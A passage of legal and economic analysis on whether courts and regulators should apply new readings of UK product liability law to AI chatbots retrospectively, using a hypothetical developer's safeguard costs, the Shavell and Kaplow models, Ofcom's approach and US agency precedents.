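Hasen (2010), in *Legal Transitions and the Problem of Reliance*, objects that the recent literature treats changes in the law like changes in the facts, and ignores the difference between making law and finding it. This is a fair objection to treating a court ruling like a natural disaster, because a judge chooses who will pay and owes them reasons. But it does not refute Kaplow's prediction that companies prepare less for losses they expect to escape.

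### Ten million pounds of safeguards

Suppose that safeguards costing £10 million before release would cut a chatbot's expected harm from £60 million to £20 million. They are worth buying whatever the law is, because they save £30 million overall. But assume for now that the developer pays for the harm only if a court later adopts the new reading with retrospective effect, and let q be the chance that it does.

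Without the safeguards, the developer expects to pay £60 million times q. With them, it expects to pay £10 million plus £20 million times q, so it buys them when q is above 0.25. If courts are certain to exempt past deployments, the developer expects to pay nothing for the harm either way, and strict liability gives it no reason to buy the safeguards, however likely the new reading is.

The threshold is the cost of a precaution divided by the harm it prevents. A £1 million filter that prevents £20 million of harm is worth buying if q is above 0.05, so even a small legal risk can justify cheap precautions.

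In early 2025, when most experts thought the Act did not cover software, a developer could reasonably have put q well below 0.25. It would then have had little reason to buy the £10 million safeguards, even if it expected any judgment to be an ordinary one. By the time q was high enough to change that decision, the developer would have had a much weaker claim to be surprised. Exempting only developers who had good reason to think q was very low might therefore reduce safety only slightly, if a court could identify them.

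Occasional exemptions would not do much damage either. If developers thought courts would exempt past deployments in one case out of ten, the threshold would rise only from 25% to about 28%. Lord Nicholls insisted that future-only rulings be altogether exceptional, which limits their effect on incentives if later judges follow him. Kaplow warns that if a government keeps granting relief after promising not to, people will come to expect it.

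### After the ruling

The developer of a hosted model must also decide what to do with it after the ruling. Suppose half the harm occurs before the ruling and half after, so that each half is £30 million without the safeguards and £10 million with them. A developer that skipped the safeguards can repair the model on the day of the ruling for £12 million, which cuts the later harm to £10 million. Keeping the model online would earn the developer another £25 million.

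If the developer is liable for the later harm, it will repair the model, because repairing leaves the developer with £3 million, while withdrawing the model leaves nothing and carrying on unchanged loses £5 million. If the developer has a permanent exemption, it will leave the model as it is, because carrying on earns the full £25 million and repairing earns only £13 million.

| Rule | Safeguards before release pay if q is above | After the ruling, a developer that skipped them |
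|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judgment | 0.31 | Repairs the model |
| Exemption that ends with continued supply | 0.83 | Repairs the model |
| Permanent exemption | Never | Leaves it unrepaired |

Under an ordinary judgment, skipping the safeguards would cost the developer £52 million: £30 million for earlier harm, £12 million for the repair and £10 million for later harm. With the safeguards already in place, the bill would be £20 million, a saving of £32 million. If the exemption covers only the earlier harm, the saving falls to £12 million, so the developer would need to be almost sure of a new reading before spending £10 million on safeguards in advance. Ending the exemption if the developer keeps supplying the chatbot therefore protects people like Ben, who used it after the ruling, but does little for those hurt before it.

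The developer of an open-weight model cannot repair copies that others hold. The threshold is therefore 0.25 again under an ordinary judgment, and 0.5 if the court exempts only injuries that occurred before the ruling. If the court exempts every copy downloaded before the ruling, the developer has no reason to buy the safeguards for those copies, even though the time before release is its best chance to make the model safe.

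The economist Steven Shavell, in *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering* (2008), explains when old equipment should be allowed to stay in use under old rules. Suppose a factory's existing safety device leaves a 7% chance of an accident that would cost $700,000, an expected loss of $49,000. A better device would reduce the chance to 5% but cost $20,000, so its price plus the remaining expected loss would be $55,000. The factory should keep the old device, even though a new factory should install the better one. If the accident would cost $900,000 and a $22,000 device would cut the risk to 4%, the factory should replace the old device, because the total would fall from $63,000 to $58,000.

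Training a model to be safe resembles installing an old safety device, because the result lasts and can be expensive to redo. Monitoring conversations is more like inspecting a tank for leaks, which a company has to pay for every year. Shavell sees no reason to exempt anyone from new standards for recurring precautions of this kind.

But Shavell's case for exemptions concerns negligence and regulation, where a court or regulator decides what precautions to require. Under strict liability he would allow none. A company that pays for all the harm it causes will keep the old device when that is cheaper, so an exemption would only weaken its incentive to take care. His argument is therefore more useful to a developer facing a new duty in negligence than to Larkspur. Larkspur could point out that the 1987 Act is milder than the strict liability in Shavell's model, because it covers only defective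 products, but the Act already makes some allowance for older products by judging them by what people could expect at the time of supply.

American power plants show what can happen when an exemption has no end date. The Clean Air Act of 1970 spared existing plants the stricter standards it set for new ones. In 2008 Shavell reported that many of the old plants were still running and produced most of the air pollution from power generation. A plant could lose its exemption if a major modification significantly increased its emissions, and companies and regulators went to court over whether work was a modification or routine maintenance.

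Shavell also warns that companies may avoid useful changes to keep an exemption. If a court used the last substantial modification as its cut-off event, Larkspur might delay a major safety improvement because making it would bring the chatbot under the new reading.

### When incentives fail or go too far

The £10 million example assumes that developers estimate q correctly. The three-person company that published a model in February 2025 may never have heard of the 1987 Act, and a risk it did not consider could not affect its spending. Kaplow acknowledges the problem, citing evidence that people underestimate the chance of serious floods. He suggests that compulsory insurance could be better than government relief, because the premium makes people take account of a risk they would otherwise ignore.

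A developer also has less reason to take care if it could not pay the claims. Suppose it has only £25 million and courts adopt the new reading. If it skipped the safeguards, it owes £60 million but can pay just £25 million. If it bought them, it has £15 million left to pay £20 million in claims. It loses everything either way, so the safeguards save it no money.

Negligence law still gives developers a reason to buy safeguards. A careful developer would spend £10 million to prevent £40 million of harm. If a developer that skips the safeguards can expect to pay more than one sixth of the £60 million in negligence claims, and one that buys them would pay none, buying them saves money even if strict liability never applies. Fear of bad publicity may give developers another reason. A future-only ruling would therefore reduce safety most where carelessness is hard to prove and the public seldom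 hears about injuries.

Liability can also discourage useful products. Parents might gain £100 million from a free chatbot that earns Larkspur only £20 million. With the safeguards in place, Larkspur would expect to lose money once q exceeded 0.5, and might not release the chatbot. Kaplow's conclusion depends on the legal change being a good one, and he accepts that expecting a court or regulator to penalise a beneficial product by mistake also does harm. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* separates whether American product liability improves safety from whether the extra safety is desirable.

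The prospect of an exemption creates the opposite problem, since companies may enter a market early to qualify. While the Larkspur case was on its way to the Supreme Court, a developer that expected the judges to exempt existing models would have had a reason to release its next model before the judgment, perhaps with less testing.

Kaplow and Shavell make a good case that a permanent exemption weakens incentives. But neither measured how companies responded to an actual retrospective ruling, so their work can't be used to estimate how many injuries an ordinary judgment would prevent.

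### Unknown dangers and unexpected law

Larkspur might try to use the 1987 Act's state-of-the-art defence, which covers defects that scientific and technical knowledge could not have revealed at the time of supply. The defence does not help producers who knew about a danger but thought the law would not make them pay for it.

Suppose that in 2026 the chatbot told a user to take two common medicines together, and the following year researchers discovered that the combination damages the liver. If the advice made the chatbot defective at all, Larkspur could probably use the defence. It would have much more trouble using it for the paracetamol answer, because the safe dose was publicly known and developers knew well before 2025 that chatbots sometimes state falsehoods with confidence. Lawyers did not expect a court to read "goods" to include software, but that is not a gap in scientific or technical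 knowledge.

Larkspur could argue that it had no way to tell in advance which answers would be wrong. The High Court rejected a similar argument in A v National Blood Authority (2001), a claim by patients who had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. The blood service knew that some donated blood was infected, but for part of the period it had no test that could identify the infected bags. Mr Justice Burton held that the defence did not cover a known risk, even if the producer could not avoid it.

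Kaplow thinks companies will look harder for hidden dangers if they may have to pay for the harm they cause, which is some reason to doubt the defence itself. But the defence depends on what producers could have discovered, so a developer cannot qualify for it simply by not testing.

### Insurers, customers and injured families

A company that fears a change in the law can rarely buy insurance against it. Shavell (2014), in *Risk Aversion and the Desirability of Attenuated Legal Change*, thinks this is mainly because such a change affects many customers at once. If 40,000 motorists each have a 1% chance of losing a $25,000 car, an insurer can cover all of them with reserves of about $12 million. To insure the same $1 billion against a change in the law, it would need the full $1 billion in reserve, because every customer could claim at the same time.

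Ordinary liability insurance is a partial exception because it usually still pays when courts widen the kind of liability it covers. Insurers can afford this because only policyholders who have hurt someone will claim. AI makes this riskier for insurers, since one fault in a popular model could injure people in thousands of homes and lead to claims against every business that had built on it.

If Larkspur's 2026 policy covered product liability in general terms, its insurer might have to pay the family even though it had charged a premium for negligence alone. The insurer could then raise the premium or exclude AI at the next renewal. Shavell cites a 1987 study which found that American insurers raised premiums dramatically after courts expanded liability, and other work which reports that they excluded more pollution claims when pollution law became stricter. This evidence does not show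 whether the insured companies became safer.

Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, notes that one traditional reason for strict liability is that manufacturers can spread losses through insurance or higher prices. Hylton (2013) observes that consumers bear at least part of the cost of product litigation. Spreading a loss works best when the company expects it. If Larkspur raised its prices in 2028 to pay for injuries in 2026, customers could switch to a newer rival with no old claims to settle, so Larkspur's shareholders would probably bear most of the cost.

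| Rule | Who mainly bears harm before the ruling | Who mainly bears harm from supply after it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judgment | Developer and its insurer | Developer and insurer, then customers through prices |
| Exemption that ends with continued supply | Injured people, unless they prove negligence | Developer and insurer, then customers through prices |
| Permanent exemption | Injured people, unless they prove negligence | Injured people, unless they prove negligence |

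Kaplow points out that large companies with many shareholders can bear risk well, because each investor loses only a little. Larkspur's owners can bear it better than a family with a seriously ill child.

The small open-weight company is different, and Shavell's 2014 article gives some support for treating it more leniently. He assumes that the people facing a change in the law dislike risk and cannot insure against the change. He shows that, in that case, the best new level of damages is lower than the harm, because slightly lower damages spare them some risk while reducing safety very little. His 2008 article, which allowed no exemption under strict liability, assumed that companies were indifferent to risk. But an English judge who finds a producer liable cannot order it to pay only 70% of a child's loss because the law was unexpected. Parliament could set a cap or phase in the new liability.

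Contracts can move the loss again. If Larkspur had already passed its liability on to a business customer, such as the maker of a medical app, it would have had less reason to buy the safeguards.

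## When a regulator, not a court, changes the reading

A court can interpret the law for Larkspur only after somebody has sued. A regulator doesn't have to wait, and it has options that a judge deciding an injured child's claim does not. It can announce that rules already in force cover chatbots, publish guidance, and give developers six months to comply before it starts to fine them. It can also choose not to open cases about past conduct.

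But a regulator cannot settle what a statute means. If Larkspur thinks the regulator has misread the law, it can go to court, where the judges will interpret the words for themselves. If they agree with the regulator, they will normally hold that the statute had this meaning all along, including during the six months. The regulator could still keep its promise not to fine anyone for that period. But if the same words also gave injured people a right to sue, the promise would not stop them.

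### Ofcom and the chatbots

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, has already applied existing law to AI in this way. It enforces the Online Safety Act 2023, which regulates certain types of online service. Chatbots are not one of those types, so Ofcom had to work out how the Act's categories applied to them.

Ofcom published its answer in November 2024 in its *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots*. The letter referred to the death of an American teenager, evidently Megan Garcia's son, who had formed a relationship with a chatbot. The Jersey Evening Post's *Ofcom warns online platforms over generative AI tools* reports the letter's two main points. If people share AI-generated text or images on a service where users see each other's posts, Ofcom treats the material as "user-generated content", as if a person had made it. It also treats an AI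 tool that can search more than one website or database as a search service.

The Online Safety Act's first duties, on illegal content, took effect in March 2025, so companies had about four months' warning. This was easier for Ofcom than it would be for a court reading the 1987 Act, because the Online Safety Act was new and nobody had spent decades relying on a different reading of it.

RPC's *Ofcom publishes an explainer on the regulation of AI chatbots* (2026) says that, on Ofcom's reading, many standalone chatbots fall outside the Act unless they let users interact, search the internet or produce pornography. Ofcom's rules would probably apply if Larkspur's chatbot looked up the dose on several websites before answering the father's question, but probably not if it answered purely from what its model had learned in training. This distinction is strange, since the chatbot that searches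 might well be safer, but Ofcom has to work with the types of service Parliament chose.

Ofcom waited more than a year after the letter to begin prominent investigations of AI services. Mondaq's *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms* describes investigations into X over its Grok chatbot and into the company Novi over its Joi.com service. Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on the Grok investigation in October.

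On 8 December 2026 ministers opened a seven-week consultation on the chatbots that fell outside Ofcom's powers (DCMS, *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots*, 2026). According to The News International's *UK moves to bring standalone AI chatbots under Online Safety Act* (2026), the aim is to let Ofcom enforce the rules on illegal content against conversational AI, media generators and coding tools. The government evidently agrees that the current wording leaves a gap.

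The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that many UK regulators deal with some AI harms but that no single body coordinates them. It wants a new regulator and a dedicated AI Bill. Until those are in place, a developer could follow Ofcom's guidance exactly and still find that another regulator reads its own statute more broadly.

### A definition that leaves no room

Product safety officials have much less freedom over chatbots. The Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 lets ministers make safety rules for products. Jones Day's *Product Regulation and Metrology Bill Receives Royal Assent* (2025) explains that the Act defines a product as a tangible item. The rules can also cover a product's intangible components, such as software.

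If a toymaker put Larkspur's model in a talking bear, ministers could therefore regulate the model as part of the bear. A chatbot that a parent opens in a browser is neither a tangible item nor a component of one. The parent's laptop is tangible, but Larkspur didn't supply it, and it works without the chatbot.

Lawyers can argue about what "goods" means in the 1987 Act, but the word "tangible" in the 2025 definition plainly excludes the browser chatbot. A regulator that wanted to cover the chatbot would need that definition amended. The 2025 definition doesn't decide what "goods" means in the older Act, though Larkspur would certainly cite it.

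### When an official assurance binds

Suppose a regulator told Larkspur in March 2025 that the rules did not cover its chatbot, then changed its mind and fined the company in 2028 for what the chatbot did in 2026. Larkspur could rely on legitimate expectation, a doctrine under which English courts sometimes hold a public body to its statements or settled practice.

The best-known case concerns Pamela Coughlan, who was severely disabled by a road accident. Her health authority had promised her and a few other patients a home for life at Mardon House in Exeter, then decided in 1998 to close it. The Court of Appeal held that breaking the promise would be so unfair as to be an abuse of power.

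The assurance has to be clear, and a habit of not enforcing the law is rarely enough. Robert Gaines-Cooper, a businessman, argued that the tax authority had a settled practice of treating people in his position as non-resident. The Supreme Court rejected his claim in 2011, and Lord Wilson said that a practice would have to be "so unambiguous, so widespread, so well-established and so well-recognised" that it amounted to a commitment. A developer who could say only that no regulator had ever taken action over a chatbot would fall far short of that standard.

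Even a clear assurance cannot change a statute. For about a century the authorities in charge of the Thames treated a stretch called Hedsor Water as private, although the public had a right to take boats along it. In 2003 the Court of Appeal refused to hold the Environment Agency to its predecessors' mistake, even though the riverside owner, Mrs Rowland, had good reason to believe the stretch was private.

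Larkspur can therefore rely more on a promise not to fine it than on a promise that the law does not apply. Parliament usually lets regulators decide whom to fine, so a court can hold them to a promise about fines, but Parliament doesn't usually let them exempt a company that the statute covers. Neither promise would bind the family in a claim for compensation, because the family had promised Larkspur nothing.

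### Quashing a decision for the future only

Regulators also make formal decisions, and people can challenge these in judicial review, where judges check whether a public body has acted lawfully. A judge can quash an unlawful decision. In *If proscribing Palestine Action was unlawful* (Public Law for Everyone, 2026), the law professor Mark Elliott explains the orthodox view that an unlawful act was never valid, so a quashing order merely confirms this.

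The result can be hard on a business that trusted the decision. Local Government Lawyer's *Claimant group wins judicial review over retrospective effect of quashing* reports a 2024 case about Harpercrewe, a housing developer that had council approval for the steps required before building. The High Court held that quashing such an approval could retrospectively invalidate the start of the development.

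Judges used to have little room to limit the retrospective effect of finding a regulation unlawful. In 2010 the Supreme Court found that rules for freezing the assets of suspected terrorists were unlawful, and the Treasury asked for time to replace them. The court refused to suspend its order because the rules were "of no effect in law" whenever the order took effect (The National Archives publishes the judgment). Five years later Mr Justice Green considered regulations that had let people copy music they owned for private use. UK Human Rights Blog's *Copying for private use* (2015) describes the puzzle of how a court could quash the regulations only from a later date if they had been invalid from the start. The judge quashed them for the future and did not decide whether earlier copying had been lawful.

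Parliament made the position clearer in 2022 with section 29A of the *Senior Courts Act 1981*, which lets a judge delay a quashing order or limit its retrospective effect. If the judge limits the retrospective effect, everyone must to that extent treat the unlawful act as though the defect had never affected it. The judge can also attach conditions to the order.

Delaying an order is easy to confuse with limiting its effect to the future. A delay gives the public body time to prepare, but once the order takes effect, it is normally fully retroactive and covers even the period of the delay.

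The official notes to the *Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022*, which created the power, give an example of the future-only version. The government sets up a licensing scheme for selling medical devices to hospitals, and a court later finds the scheme partly unlawful. The court quashes it only for the future, which stops new licences but leaves existing ones valid, so hospitals don't suddenly lose their suppliers.

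Before using either power, the judge must consider:

- the nature and circumstances of the legal defect
- any harm to good administration from using the power or not using it
- the interests or expectations of people who would benefit from the quashing
- the interests or expectations of people who relied on the unlawful act
- anything that those responsible for the act have done, proposed or promised to do, if relevant
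- any other relevant matter

The list in section 29A is more favourable to reliance than Lord Nicholls was in Re Spectrum Plus. A judge must consider people who relied on the challenged act whenever the power is in question, not just in extreme cases. Section 29A has no threshold of exceptionality, whereas Lady Hale still described a future-only reading of the law as "wholly exceptional" in *Black*, a 2017 case about whether the smoking ban bound the Crown (quoted in Kohli and Calzavara, *Remedies in Judicial Review*, 2026).

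The government's original Bill would have required a judge to delay the order or limit its effect on the past wherever that offered adequate redress, unless there was "good reason not to do so" (Taylor Wessing, 2022). The House of Lords voted to remove this presumption. It also voted to remove future-only orders altogether (Parallel Parliament, 2022). The government gave up the presumption but kept the orders. James Cartlidge, the minister, told MPs that the presumption was meant to build up case law quickly, and that he now accepted it was unnecessary (Law Gazette).

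The case law has built up slowly. The main example is a 2023 claim by the charity ECPAT against Kent County Council, which had stopped accepting some of the asylum-seeking children who arrived alone at Dover, while the Home Office routinely put children in hotels instead. Mr Justice Chamberlain quashed the arrangement between the council and the Home Office but delayed the order for three weeks. He said the new power was for cases where "real harm would be caused if that conduct had to stop immediately". *Remedial Discretion in Judicial Review* (2024), a note in the Cambridge Law Journal, reports that he attached four conditions to this order and six to a related one, then held further hearings to check on progress.

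Kohli and Calzavara call ECPAT the only known use in a civil case. They also describe two criminal cases in which judges quashed decisions about keeping defendants in custody, but delayed the orders so that a court could reconsider bail. In a case brought by Kirklees Council, the judge refused to delay the order. There may be other uses, because Trowers & Hamlins describe a 2023 order on agency workers that took effect only on 10 August and, according to the Cambridge note, courts often don't publish the terms of their orders.

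In every use of section 29A that Kohli and Calzavara list, the court delayed the effect of a quashing order. They give no example of a judge using the section to limit an order's retrospective effect, so AI developers would be asking for something with hardly any track record.

Suppose a regulator formally exempted consumer chatbots from a set of safety rules in 2025, and in 2028 a parents' group proved that the regulator had no power to do so. Larkspur might then ask for a limit, and it could show the judge an official document it had relied on, which is much better evidence than a common opinion among lawyers. Reopening three years of decisions might also harm good administration. But under the notes to the 2022 Act, judges should ask whether a limit would prejudice people's rights to compensation, and children hurt in the meantime might have such rights. The judge could perhaps use a condition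 to protect Larkspur from fines without affecting the children's claims.

Whether a court quashes a decision only for the future can depend heavily on who would be harmed. Elliott gives the example of the ban on the group Palestine Action, which the High Court held unlawful in February 2026. Elliott thought it very unlikely that a judge would quash the ban only for the future, because hundreds of people accused of supporting the group would then remain open to conviction. Beswick would go further and reject future-only quashing, for much the same reasons that count against future-only rulings between private parties.

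Larkspur could not use section 29A against the family, because a shared belief that software isn't "goods" is not a decision anyone can quash.

### New rules in old cases: the American approach

American agencies can make policy by issuing regulations for the future, or by announcing a new principle when they decide an individual case. The second method raises the same problem of retroactivity as a court judgment.

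The leading decision is SEC v Chenery (1947). The managers of a water company bought its preferred shares while planning its reorganisation. No rule forbade this, and the Securities and Exchange Commission did not accuse them of fraud. But it refused to let them exchange the shares for a stake in the new company on the same terms as other investors, allowing them only what they had paid, plus interest. The Supreme Court upheld the decision. "Every case of first impression has a retroactive effect", it said, whether a court or an agency decides it. The test is whether applying the decision retroactively would do more harm than a result that defeats the statute's purpose. Justice Jackson, dissenting, thought the Court had let an agency take away the benefit of lawful purchases without legal justification.

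In 1972 a federal appeals court in Washington considered whether a new agency rule on rehiring strikers should apply to past conduct. It weighed five factors, which were whether the issue was new, whether the agency had abandoned a well-established practice or only filled a gap, how much the company had relied on the old rule, how heavy the burden on the company would be, and how strongly the statute's purpose favoured applying the new rule anyway.

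The question about gaps would count against Larkspur. If an agency had never addressed chatbots, its first decision on them would probably fill a gap. The Chevron Oil test was more favorable to companies on open questions.

Christopher v SmithKline (2012) is more useful to developers. Drug companies had long treated the sales representatives who visit doctors as "outside salesmen", who have no right to overtime pay, and the Department of Labor had never taken action against them for it. In 2009, the Department began telling courts, in lawsuits to which it was not a party, that the representatives were entitled to overtime. Michael Christopher and a colleague relied on this view in their suit against their employer, SmithKline.

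By five votes to four, the Supreme Court refused to defer to the department. Deference would have exposed the industry to massive liability for conduct before the announcement, and the Court thought the risk of "unfair surprise" was acute after a "very lengthy period of conspicuous inaction". A developer of a 2025 chatbot could make the same complaint, but could point to only about three years of inaction.

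Christopher limits the weight that judges give an agency's opinion, not how far back the statute applies. The Court went on to interpret the law for itself and agreed with the employer. If it had agreed with the salesmen, they could have claimed overtime for past work, even if that reading surprised the employer. The decision matters less now because in Loper Bright (2024) the Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies merely because a statute is ambiguous. American regulators are therefore closer to Ofcom's position than they used to be.

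### Fines for the past and orders for the present

The Federal Trade Commission is testing how far existing law applies to AI companies. It can act against "unfair or deceptive" practices, a standard broad enough that it needn't decide whether a chatbot is a product. CBS News reported that the agency was looking into possible breaches of consumer protection law and had sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October 2026). Axios reported that people at other AI companies had also received demands for testimony (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, October 2026). An inquiry is not a finding that anyone broke the law, and the agency may take no action.

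If the Commission does act, the statute gives it less power over past conduct than over present conduct, which gives companies some protection against surprise. For a first breach of the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices, the Commission usually cannot impose a fine, but it can order the company to stop and seek fines if the company disobeys. To win money for consumers after such an order, it generally has to show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

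Suppose the Commission decided in 2028 that it was unfair to offer a chatbot to parents without checks on its answers about children's medicines. It could order Larkspur to add the checks to the 2025 model straight away. The model's age would be no defence, because Larkspur would still be running it. But the Commission would have trouble getting money from Larkspur for answers the model gave in 2026, unless the company had also misled parents about how safe those answers were.

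British regulators can often penalise past conduct and set deadlines for future compliance at the same time. Ofcom (2026) fined the provider of a pornography site £700,000 in September for having no age checks, and another £30,000 for ignoring a demand for information. The site has since introduced checks. The fine for past conduct was easy to justify because the duty was already clear. Five days later, Ofcom (2026) warned other companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes. A regulator that adopts a surprising reading of an old statute could sensibly start with a similar deadline and fine only the companies that miss it.

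The line between past and present is less clear when an order covers what a company has already built. In 2021 the Commission settled a case against Everalbum, a photo storage company that it accused of misleading users about facial recognition. The settlement required Everalbum to delete certain photos and the models it had developed with them. The company paid no fine but lost the product of years of work. Axios reported that Anthropic had warned the current inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how its models are designed.

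Such orders also do little about open-weight models, since Dan would still have his copy. And even if Larkspur fixed its hosted chatbot the day after an order, the girl with liver damage would still need a court to decide whether the 1987 Act had covered the chatbot in 2026.
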